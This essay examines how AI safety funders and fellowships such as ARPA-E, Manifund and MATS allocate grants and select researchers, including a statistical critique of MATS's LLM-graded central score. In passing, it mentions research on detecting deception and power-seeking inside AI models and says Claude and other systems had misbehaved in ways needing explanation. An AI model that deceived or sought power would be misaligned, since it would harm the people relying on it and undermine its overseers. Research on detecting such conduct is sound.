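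Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. To see how often directors departed from the reviewers, they worked out which proposals each programme would have chosen by average score. Of the 165 projects finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent would not have been chosen on that basis. If directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so the scores had some influence but were far from decisive.

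Directors were more likely to pick proposals with higher average scores. When averages were equal, they preferred proposals that divided the reviewers. One high score seemed to help a proposal even if other reviewers were unimpressed, and one low score did little harm. Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", though only about 2 percent of reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 the study tested.

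Three quarters of the finished projects had produced a publication, a patent application or progress toward the market, such as private investment. The projects that reviewers would have rejected did about as well as the others. After adjustments for budget, programme and type of organization, they were 4 percentage points more likely to have at least one of these results, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −10 to +18 points. The clearest exception was that projects with a low bottom score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

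This suggests that once a director wanted a project, the reviewers' average score added little to predictions of its early results. It doesn't show that directors chose better than reviewers would have, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have produced. Directors also manage the projects they select, and may work harder on their own favourites. And the breakthroughs that ARPA-E hopes for could take decades.

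Wang's study of rejected machine learning papers found no benefit from backing papers with only one supporter. ARPA-E's directors had much more information than a single high score. They read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and some gave less weight to reviewers who were outside their specialty or known to be harsh. They could also compare all the proposals in a programme and deliberately fund different routes to the same goal. The battery programme, for instance, supported new anode materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium. A regrantor with $100,000 sees only part of the field and can't plan the variety of work across it.

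The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes the directors' autonomy as important to the agency's work. An alignment funder could copy the arrangement by giving a few full-time staff their own programmes and sending every proposal to outside reviewers whose scores are advisory. If it also tracked rejected applicants, it could check whether its staff chose better projects than the reviewers would have.

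### Giving every scientist a share

A more radical proposal would make every researcher a regrantor. Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2013), in *Collective allocation of science funding*, suggest paying each scientist the same base amount every year and requiring everyone to pass on a fixed fraction of all they receive. The idea later acquired the name self-organized fund allocation. If B is the base amount and F the fraction passed on, then each year:

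- a scientist's money = B + gifts other scientists made the year before
- the amount passed on = F × that money

Suppose the base grant B is $100,000 and the fraction F that each scientist gives away is one half. A scientist who receives $200,000 from colleagues then has $300,000, spends half on research and gives away the other half. Over time the average scientist receives B/(1 − F), or $200,000 a year, and spends half of it. Scientists whom colleagues trust get more to spend and more influence over everyone else's funding, without applications or panels.

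To test the idea, Bollen and colleagues simulated 867,872 authors who each divided their donations according to whom they had cited in the previous five years. With F at one half, simulated funding was about as unequal as actual US funding. Among the 65,610 people they could match to grant records, the correlation between simulated and actual funding was 0.27, so simulated funding explains only about 7 percent of the variation in actual funding. That is much weaker than the high individual-level similarity the paper claims. Even a close match would only have shown that the scheme could reproduce existing choices more cheaply. Citations also favour people who are already well known, and real donors might behave differently.

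Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science*, worry that the scheme could reward salesmanship. They would use software to detect friends who fund one another. A rule suggested in the earlier paper would bar people from funding close collaborators, advisers and former students. In alignment research, that rule would have stopped Hubinger from funding Hoogland. A field this small may have to choose between preventing favouritism and using what people know about one another.

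Nobody seems to have tried the scheme with real research budgets. *Research funding may be allocated differently* (Kleis, 2016) reports that the Dutch government accepted a parliamentary motion to experiment with new funding methods, with this scheme as a possible model. In 2022, *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6*, a report by particle physicists, still described the Dutch pilot as a proposal. *Using democracy to award research funding* asked Australian researchers to name the ten scientists who most deserved support, but no money depended on their answers.

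Manifund is moving a little in this direction. The people it would like as regrantors in 2026 include Hoogland and four others who received early grants through the programme. This rewards successful grantees with influence, but people chosen by one group of regrantors may then help choose the next grantees.

### Is a regrantor's first $100,000 better than a professional's last?

Manifund argues that donors should trust part-time grantmakers, even though full-time specialists exist, because many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A regrantor starts with the best projects they know, whereas a professional with a large budget has already funded the best projects and is choosing among weaker ones.

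A regrantor who works five hours a month, or 60 hours a year, gives out about $1,700 in grants per hour. If professionals are each responsible for $31 million to $62 million a year, as the figures given earlier imply, they must commit roughly $15,000 to $31,000 per working hour. A regrantor can therefore give each dollar ten to twenty times as much attention. However, some of those hours come from leading alignment researchers such as Nanda and Hubinger, who could spend them on research or mentoring.

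The claim is most convincing for small grants to people whom the regrantor knows and a foundation doesn't, such as the $7,200 for Rob Long. Long was already an expert on AI consciousness but was unsure whether to ask for money at all, and a foundation with hundreds of grants to manage would probably not have noticed. The claim is less convincing for grants to established organizations that professionals can assess just as well, such as Forethought and Lightcone, which together received a quarter of the money in the 2025 cycle.

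A professional funder that has run short of good projects can save its last $100,000 for next year, so the regrantor's grant has to be better than a future grant as well as a weak current one.

Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026, which could give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Its argument better supports the smaller budgets, which are more likely to go to projects that only the regrantor knows about. A few proven regrantors can clearly spend more. Nanda gave away about $450,000 in the 2025 cycle, but $200,000 of it went to Forethought, which four other regrantors also chose.

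## Should the programme or the mentor choose new researchers?

A mentor who picks a fellow is much like a regrantor, since nobody else has to agree to the choice. The mentor has more at stake, though, because they will spend months working with the person they chose. They also know their project's needs in more detail than a central office could. But a programme can test every applicant in the same way and spare its mentors hundreds of hours of reading applications.

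### The chain of trust at MATS

MATS places junior researchers with AI safety mentors, in cohorts that start two or three times a year. For its winter 2027 cohort, it offers each fellow housing, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. At those rates, a cohort of 120 costs about $5.2 million before housing and staff, more than twice what Manifund's regrantors gave away in 2025.

In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan describes how MATS divided up its places for winter 2024–25. 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. Its staff aren't experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on what Filan calls a "chain of trust":

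1. Staff choose advisors. They listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These came from non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations.
2. Advisors rate the would-be mentors, concentrating on those in their own fields. The median applicant had four ratings.
3. Staff average the ratings, allowing for advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, they accepted anyone with at least 7 out of 10, and some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.
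4. Mentors choose their fellows, who often choose their own projects.

Allocation is therefore centralized when the advisors choose mentors and distributed when the mentors choose fellows. If the advisors think little of a researcher's approach, that researcher gets no fellows, however many newcomers would like to work on it. But a mentor the advisors have approved can take a fellow whom nobody else wants.

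The wide band between 5 and 7 makes sense because an average of about four ratings is imprecise. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panel can't separate proposals. MATS instead uses its close calls to add variety, and it gives special attention to advisors who specialize in neglected areas. Filan explains that this was partly meant to counter biases in the choice of advisors. But this approach can't help a mentor whose average is below 5, and it leaves the staff to decide which areas are neglected.

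The advisors also influenced how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, staff considered ratings from earlier fellows and from MATS's research managers, so a good researcher who supervises badly may get fewer fellows next time.

At first, MATS gave only totals for its advisors, such as how many worked in each field. In the comments on Filan's post, one reader objected that these totals gave outsiders almost no way to check the chain, and asked for names. MATS replied that advisors could be more honest about their colleagues if they didn't fear reprisals, and that it had promised not to name them without their consent. The reader then suggested making disclosure optional, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had done for its recommenders.

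MATS later named some of the advisors without revealing their ratings. This is a reasonable compromise, because people outside MATS can now look for gaps in the advisors' expertise or close working ties among them, though they still can't see who supported whom.

### How other programmes choose

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs selects its participants centrally. According to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, applicants take a skills assessment and an interview. Participants spend their first week studying possible projects and then state their preferences, and LASR sorts them into teams of three or four with a supervisor. Anthropic's fellowship also lets fellows choose a project after they join, when mentors pitch their ideas.

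Fellows benefit when a programme chooses people before projects, because they know more about the options by the time they have to decide. But such a programme needs people who could do well on several projects, so it may turn away someone with an unusual specialty whom one mentor would have gladly taken.

AI Safety Camp, an online programme, lets project leads review applications and choose their own teams. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* explains that the organizers first help would-be leads improve their proposals, then judge the revised versions and refuse any project that they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. Mentors at SPAR, a part-time remote programme, also decide whom to accept and can turn everyone down. A central check on projects offers some protection against harmful work without requiring the organizers to judge hundreds of applicants.

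Pivotal, another fellowship, has become less centralized. It used to select fellows and then find them mentors. In 2025, *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* announced that people would apply directly to one or more mentors, so that projects would be well defined from the start. MATS moved in the opposite direction soon afterwards and has data from before and after the change.

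### MATS moves to a central score

The data are in MATS's analysis of its fellow selection, a collection of 31 short studies dated May 10, 2026. It lists no author, but it is presumably internal work, since it draws on applicants' records and makes recommendations for the next cohort. Its technical notes refer to an instruction file for Anthropic's AI model Claude, which suggests that an AI system did some of the analysis.

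In cohorts 7 and 8, each stream screened its own applicants. In cohort 9, human reviewers added a partial central review. In cohort 10, which ran in summer 2026, language models graded the applications and their scores largely determined which applicants reached the mentors, though the mentors still ranked the people they wanted.

MATS's public pages support this outline but don't mention the score. For cohort 9, MATS required everyone to apply directly to at least one stream. Its page for winter 2027 describes central evaluations followed by mentors' rankings.

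MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for cohort 10:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

On these figures, the central score ruled out 1,187 people and the mentors turned down 615, so most rejections happened before a mentor saw the application. (Other parts of the analysis count 1,059 people as having reached the mentors.)

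For empirical research, the largest track, the score ran from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30 percent and mathematics 20 percent. The relevance score was 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant.

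An applicant who gets 3 for everything scores 3.0 with directly relevant experience but only 2.4 with distant experience, slightly below the 2.46 average of those who reached the mentors. This discount is reasonable if fellows have only three months to produce something. But it disadvantages people from other fields, who kept new ideas coming in Sakamoto's simulation, and a mentor who wants an outsider may never see the application.

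MATS chose the weights by judgement, and they turn out to matter little. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that equal weights for all five skills predicted the mentors' choices as well as the official weights did. Weights fitted to the data did slightly better, as expected when the same data are used to fit and test them.

The strongest argument for a central score is the time it saves. Completed applications grew from 878 in cohort 7 to more than 2,200. Applicants who got past the score in cohort 10 sent 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or about 200 per stream. If everyone who passed the first screen had applied at the same rate, each stream would have received about 370. At five minutes per application, the score saved about 15 hours per stream.

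Screening by score probably saved applicants far more time. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow accepted for autumn 2026 suggests allowing 12 hours to answer streams' questions. If all 1,187 people screened out had done this, they would have spent about 14,000 hours on applications that mostly had little chance.

### Did the fellows get better?

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares how mentors rated their fellows during the programme. Each rating averages four marks out of ten, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

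| Cohort | Who screened applicants | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Each stream | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | Each stream | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | Each stream, with partial central review | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |
| 10 | Central score, then each stream | no data | no data | no data |

According to the analysis, partial central review produced no clear jump in quality. The summary gives the share of highly rated fellows as about 25 to 35 percent throughout, but the table shows 40 percent for cohort 9, the cohort that matters most here. The summary therefore makes the results look flatter than they are.

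Cohort 9's average rating was about 0.29 points higher than that of cohorts 7 and 8 combined. Based on the spread of the ratings, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from just above zero to about 0.55. The share rated 8 or higher rose from 28 to 40 percent, with an interval for the increase from about zero to 23 points. This could be a useful improvement, but it could also be ordinary variation, because cohort 9's average was 0.18 points above cohort 7's, and cohort 7's was above cohort 8's by the same amount even though those two cohorts used the same system.

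The systems may also have differed less than their labels suggest. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses central review scores for cohort 8 as well as cohort 9. Either reviewers graded cohort 8's applications afterwards, or that cohort wasn't entirely decentralized.

A bigger difficulty is that mentors rate people they chose themselves. A mentor may not want to admit to a poor choice, and may give most fellows a 7 however strong the cohort is. There is also no way to know how the rejected applicants would have done.

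The four marks also measure much the same thing. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the marks. This looks like a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every mark.

MATS's other measures don't settle the matter. Each fellow writes a research plan, which reviewers grade separately. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that these grades correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9) and hardly at all with later publications. Publications also come too slowly to settle it. After about six months, only 14 percent of cohort 9's fellows had published anything.

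Cohort 10 is the first with a central score, and it hadn't started when the analysis appeared. MATS doesn't seem to have published the cohort's mentor ratings since. Those ratings will be hard to interpret, because MATS moved most of the screening to the centre and replaced human graders with language models at the same time. If cohort 10 does worse than cohort 9, either change could be the cause.

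Weak evidence suggests that the graders matter. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a language model to sort the skills on old CVs into three levels. Counts of skills at each level explained about 5 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17 percent. With so few fellows, three useless predictors would appear to explain 4 or 5 percent by chance, so the counts probably predicted very little. But the full cohort 10 score uses much more than these counts, and nobody has run it on the earlier cohorts.

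### How well does the score match mentors' choices?

There is no performance data for cohort 10, but the composite score can be compared with the mentors' own decisions. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an area under the curve of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, among applicants for empirical research whose applications reached the mentors.

The figure for the whole pool is 0.82, but this is misleading. People with low scores rarely reached a mentor, so the score itself caused rejections that it appeared to predict.

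A score that matched mentors' choices perfectly could replace them, but it would also repeat their mistakes, so closer agreement isn't necessarily better. At 0.68, the score agrees with mentors often enough to help with screening, but in many decisions the score and the mentor's judgment reflect different information.

MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how each stream ranked its favourites with their central scores. Across 25 streams, the correlation ranges from −0.60 to +0.88. The analysis takes this as a sign that streams differ greatly in how closely they follow the score, and suggests talking to those with negative correlations.

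Chance can explain nearly all of this range. Each stream ranked between 5 and 24 people, and a correlation based on five people can easily be 0.5 too high or too low. If the true correlation with the score were the same in every stream, samples of these sizes would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.41. The observed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.42 and an average of 0.15. Mentors may well want different things, but these correlations don't show that they do. They do suggest that once mentors have picked out the people they like, the score is little help in predicting whom they will like best.

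### Language models as advisors to mentors

Language models also gave each stream recommendations on its applicants, from "strong reject" to "strong advance". MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7 percent of the applications that streams later ranked.

The model recommended advancing 91 percent of all applications, so it could hardly have missed many. The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9 percent of the applications marked "strong advance", 2.1 percent of those marked "lean advance" and 0.7 percent of those marked for rejection. Streams could see this advice, so part of the pattern may come from mentors skipping applicants the model rated poorly.

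This level of accuracy is enough to help a mentor decide what to read first, but not to choose fellows, since even a "strong advance" led to a ranking only about once in 17 cases. Many of the others were probably good applicants the stream had no room for.

Mentors also catch things that automatic tests miss. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that applicants who cheated on a test of research judgement got high scores, but that mentors rarely ranked them.

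### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

Cohorts 7 to 9 took the same commercial coding test, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the results with both admission and mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | Predicting admission (0.5 is chance) | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

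Applicants who scored high on the test were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher than the lower scorers who also got in. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The result is less strange than it looks, because only people who were admitted have ratings. Fellows admitted despite poor coding scores are usually stronger in other ways, such as having a good research record, and this can hide the value of coding.

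Suppose that, across all applicants, coding scores have a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, and a measure of research ability that is uncorrelated with coding scores has a correlation of 0.4. If a programme gives the two equal weight and admits the top tenth, the correlation between coding scores and performance among those admitted is about −0.07. The coding test therefore looks useless or even slightly harmful in that group, although it helps predict performance across all applicants.

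In this example, the programme gave the coding test as much weight as research ability, when it should have given it half as much. MATS's data therefore support reducing the test's weight more clearly than abolishing it. MATS seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since its winter 2027 application still includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for applicants who get far enough, alongside a test of "research taste".

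The same problem affects every comparison between applications and ratings. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the application data together explain 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings for cohorts 7, 8 and 9. (Its text gives the total as less than 25 percent, but the figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher.) With around nine predictors and only 55 fellows in cohort 9, data unrelated to the ratings would explain about 17 percent of the variation by chance, so the true figures are probably lower. But they would be higher if MATS could include how rejected applicants would have performed.

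*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, an older example from a student group, reports that interview scores failed to predict how engaged the group's fellows later became. Commenters raised the same objection, that the group had data only on people it had admitted. The objection is weaker for the two spring rounds, when the group interviewed 22 people and admitted most of them.

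### People the score would have missed

In Cohort 10, a few pathways let applicants reach mentors without qualifying on the central score, and the results give a rough idea of whom that score misses. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 people who advanced this way because a language model rated them a good fit for particular streams. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11 percent), compared with 19 percent of everyone who reached mentors in the empirical track.

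These 13 people would have been false negatives if the score had been the only way through. There were probably more among the other 892 empirical applicants the score stopped, who had no such exception. If mentors would have ranked even 3 percent of those 892, they missed about 27 people, a substantial number compared with the 147 they did rank.

One stream runs its own admissions process. The main applicant pool also included 23 of its trainees, and the central process had rejected 14 of them. Eight of those 14 still ended up on a stream's list, probably that stream's own. According to the analysis, their scores were low rather than borderline. Either the mentor saw abilities that the score doesn't measure or the mentor has poor judgement, and only the trainees' later research can show which.

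When streams choose separately, one can accept an applicant the others reject. The fellow who described applying for autumn 2026 had no machine learning experience on their CV and did badly on the coding assessment. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them. A panel that averaged the nine opinions would almost certainly have rejected them. It's too early to say whether accepting them was the right decision.

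In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the central stage works like a hierarchy and the streams like a polyarchy. More streams give an unusual applicant more chances, but only if the applicant passes the central stage. If that stage rejects half of the unusual applicants whom some mentor would have wanted, adding mentors cannot reduce the loss below half.

A programme could reduce this loss by giving each stream a few golden tickets, which would let it consider people rejected because of their scores. But mentors would mostly use them for people they already know. Contacts already have a lot of influence. In MATS's data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other type of reference. The analysis recommends pointing these references out to mentors. This would help mentors find people whom trusted colleagues can vouch for, but would make it harder for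 newcomers without such contacts to be selected.

Centralization doesn't seem to have changed men's and women's relative chances of getting in. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 8.3 percent of men and 7.0 percent of women passed in cohort 10, compared with 8.1 and 8.4 percent in the three earlier cohorts combined. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The final matching uses fellows' rankings as well as mentors'. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that 37 percent of the 108 people who accepted a place in cohort 10 joined their first-choice stream, and 61 percent joined one of their top three. Most of the rest had accepted a lower choice or had not listed the stream they joined.

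### What happens when managers overrule a test?

Employers face a similar choice between a standard test and the judgement of the recruit's future supervisor. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could see the test's recommendation but were free to ignore it.

An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* explains that 131 locations began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15 percent longer.

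The researchers then compared managers who had similar applicants but overruled the test at different rates. Those who overruled it more often made worse hires on average. If they had done so because they knew something useful, their hires should have been at least as good. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or poor judgement.

This result is a warning for programmes that trust mentors completely. A mentor who is sure they can spot talent in a 25-minute interview may be wrong, as these managers were. But there are three reasons to hesitate before applying the result to alignment research.

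The most important difference is that the firms' test had been shown to lead to hires who stayed longer, so ignoring it made hiring worse. MATS's central score has so far been shown to predict only whom mentors choose. Among 87 applicants, it had almost no correlation with results on a work test designed by Anthropic, but these applicants' central scores were similar to begin with, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Until MATS knows that the score predicts good research, it has no basis for overruling mentors with it.

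Service workers at one firm do much the same job, so one test can suit all of them, but a theorist and an engineer who tests AI models need different skills. A mentor also has a stronger reason to choose well than a manager filling one of many posts, because the mentor supervises the fellow personally and often hopes to write a paper with them.

### Supervisors and doctoral students

Doctoral admissions would be a closer comparison. Some university departments select students by committee, and others let individual professors accept them. A study comparing the later research of students admitted each way would be very useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

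The closest evidence is about what happens after admission. *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment* (2020), a study at an Australian university, found that students with experienced, research-intensive supervisors published more, were cited more and were less likely to drop out. Students' earlier academic results and research training were unrelated to how well they did. Times Higher Education's *‘Nurture trumps nature’ in PhD success* (2020) reports that poorly guided students were up to three times as likely to leave.

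Like most such studies, this one includes only students whom the university had admitted. Good supervisors may also attract students who are better in ways that grades don't capture. Still, if supervision matters as much as the study suggests, choosing mentors well is probably more important than choosing fellows well, because a poor mentor can waste three or four places in every cohort, while a poor fellow wastes one place for a few months.

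If so, the steps most worth checking are the first ones in MATS's process, where staff choose advisors and advisors rate mentors. These steps have been studied much less than fellows have. The 2026 analysis includes 31 studies of fellows, but none of its main findings concern whether advisors' ratings predict which mentors do well. MATS could test this, because it collects advisors' ratings before a cohort and fellows' ratings of their mentors afterwards.

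### How a programme could find out

For now, the best-supported arrangement is for the programme to screen out clearly weak applicants and for mentors to choose among the rest. Panels of grant reviewers are better at recognizing weak applications than at ranking strong ones. In MATS's data, mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring deciles of the applicants who reached them, so a low cutoff would lose few people they want. It is not yet known how much higher the cutoff should be, but a programme could find out with fairly little effort.

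MATS could estimate how often mentors would rank the applicants it rejects. It could take 100 people at random from those it would reject on score, and pass them on to mentors without saying which they are. If mentors ranked five of them, the true rate among all rejected applicants would probably be between 2 and 11 percent. Reading the extra applications would take each stream an hour or two.

Finding out who does better research would take a larger test. Half of the streams, chosen at random, could receive only applicants who had passed the central score, while the other half received all applicants. Researchers who didn't know which half a fellow came from would then rate the fellows' finished work, so that mentors weren't judging their own choices. If these ratings varied about as much as mentors' ratings do now, a cohort of 120 could reliably detect a difference of about half a point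 out of ten, and three cohorts could detect a difference of 0.3. Fellows in the same stream tend to resemble one another, so the test would need somewhat more fellows than these figures suggest.

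## How varied is the alignment research that gets support?

Fellowship programmes publish lists of their projects and mentors, which show what kinds of research newcomers are learning to do. Garg went through the lists from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each project or mentor stream with research themes. The first theme in Garg's findings is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

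The entries on the four lists represent different amounts of work. A MATS stream can include several full-time fellows, while SPAR's projects are part-time. MATS had 46 streams in summer 2026 and SPAR listed 137 projects that spring, so SPAR would supply three quarters of a combined list of the two. A theme popular at SPAR could seem to dominate the field even if few people worked on it full-time. Weighting each entry by the hours fellows spend on it would be better.

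Many projects also belong to several themes. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, offered a SPAR project on detecting signs of deception and power-seeking inside AI models. SPAR tags it as alignment, mechanistic interpretability and AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do). Someone counting themes could count it as a full project under each tag or as a third of a project under each, and across a long list that choice could change which theme ranks first.

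MATS uses much broader categories. Its *Stream overview* for winter 2026 lists empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organizations. But most fellows are concentrated in a few of these areas. In the summer 2026 cohort, roughly 147 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked were in the empirical track.

### The same label can cover different bets

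A simple way to measure variety is to convert the themes' shares of a list into an "effective number" of themes:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the first theme's share of the projects, p₂ the second's, and so on. If half the projects are on interpretability and five other themes have a tenth each, the effective number is 3.3. If the person counting then splits interpretability into two equal themes, the effective number rises to 5.7, even though the projects are the same.

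There is a good case for splitting interpretability into two categories. Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, while others want tools that solve a particular safety problem, such as catching a model that lies. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a page for applicants to Nanda's stream, Nanda has grown more pessimistic about the first approach since mid-2024 and more optimistic about the second. Someone who joined the stream in 2023 and someone who joined in 2026 would both count under interpretability, but they might well have worked on different approaches.

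Projects with different labels can also depend on the same assumption. An interpretability project and a project to build a lie detector might both fail if models don't represent deception in a form that anyone can recover. Finding these shared assumptions would require asking each mentor what would make their project fail, then grouping projects by the answers. That would take much longer than labelling themes, but it would give better evidence of whether the projects' chances of success are independent.

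### Do jobs and grants discourage ambition?

Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished the median AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and complained that jobs and funding reward the opposite. Braun, who works on interpretability, later defined ambitious work as attempts to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve people's ability to control or guide AI. Braun's examples included deep learning theory, some interpretability, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems.

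Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff toward problems that matter to the companies now, but he didn't think the same was true of grants. Braun replied that all the directions on the list had some funding, but that ambitious proposals are hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. One of the directions was Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI, and Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. If so, even a funder that approves every ambitious proposal it receives could lose most of the people able to do the work to better-paid jobs.

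Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million that Coefficient had granted over the previous year for ambitious technical work. Nadeau counted only recipients who were trying to reduce misalignment risk, knew the field's literature well, and used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The $40 million is about 11 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient counted as its AI safety giving in 2025, although the periods don't match exactly. Nadeau said that Coefficient wanted to spend more on such work and that the figure didn't settle how strongly funders' incentives discourage it.

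A few weeks later, Resolution announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient. Resolution's work may not all meet Nadeau's criteria, but if even a quarter of it did, the grant alone would double the total. After this, it would be hard to argue that large funders refuse to back ambitious research, though a researcher with an unusual idea and no reputation may still find it very hard to get a grant.

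John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argued in 2024 that the field drifts toward easier problems even when funders aren't timid. Newcomers can't see how to start on the hardest problems, so they choose something more tractable and find a reason it might help. The easier projects produce results, which attract colleagues and money, and the next newcomers learn from these projects what alignment research looks like. People who stay with the hard problems have little to show for years. Wentworth compared choosing the easier problems to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

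If Wentworth is right, adding independent grantmakers won't help much, since they will all see the same promising results on the same easier problems. His argument is difficult to test because researchers disagree about which problems are essential and which are hard. Work on easier problems also gives quick feedback, as Jacob Pfau pointed out in reply to Braun. Pfau added that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field and shouldn't be much more ambitious, but he accepted that too many narrow projects could distort people's idea of what research is.

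Ambitious proposals may also have too few qualified judges. A commenter called yams thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate them, and that most of them had strong opinions and favourite research directions. But Braun knew that leading interpretability researchers get far fewer questions about funding proposals than they could handle, and expected the same in other areas. A funder could easily test Braun's claim by sending its next ten ambitious proposals to researchers it doesn't normally consult.

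### When an approach attracts too many people

Shlegeris thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. Shlegeris also thought its ambitious tone had made the research worse by encouraging exaggerated claims of progress. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, had pursued its ambitious work, but couldn't name any ambitious direction that deserved stronger incentives.

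This complicates Braun's complaint, because ambitious interpretability was popular with newcomers, and AI companies paid people to do it. A funder that rewards ambition may just add people to a crowded field. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the thread, doubted that ambition was the right thing to encourage at all. He argued that people who try to be ambitious often ignore interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale up.

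Variety is worth paying for only if the neglected approaches have a reasonable chance of working. Suppose twenty teams have a 40 percent chance of solving a problem with a popular approach, and one more team would raise this to 40.5 percent. A neglected approach to the same problem adds something only in the 60 percent of cases where the popular one fails. If the two approaches' chances of success are independent, the neglected one needs a chance of more than about 0.83 percent to be a better use of the money. Much of the disagreement between Braun and Shlegeris is about whether approaches such as agent foundations meet a threshold like this, and neither offered a number.

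Interpretability research has since moved toward near-term uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda, and others) explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates more on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in ways that needed explaining.

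These are good reasons, and the two teams may have responded sensibly to the same evidence. But newcomers often follow the leading teams, so the field could abandon full reverse-engineering too early. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that gives some reason to continue. Cammarata examined neurons in the AI model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90 percent seemed to have one main job, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. This is still a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, understanding a whole network may be much easier than researchers had assumed. The field would miss results like this if everyone changed direction together.

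### Do judges fund people like themselves?

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. Green-Lowe also estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and suggested that grantmakers from research backgrounds feel more comfortable funding research.

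Academic-style thinkers make up 80 percent of the grantmakers, and researchers make up a similar share, 75 percent, of the people working in governance. One would expect roughly this if grantmakers favoured people like themselves, but also if grantmakers and applicants came from the same small community, or if donors believed in research and hired grantmakers who agreed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving its circle. Such a field could easily produce grantmakers and grantees with similar backgrounds even if every grantmaker judged applications fairly.

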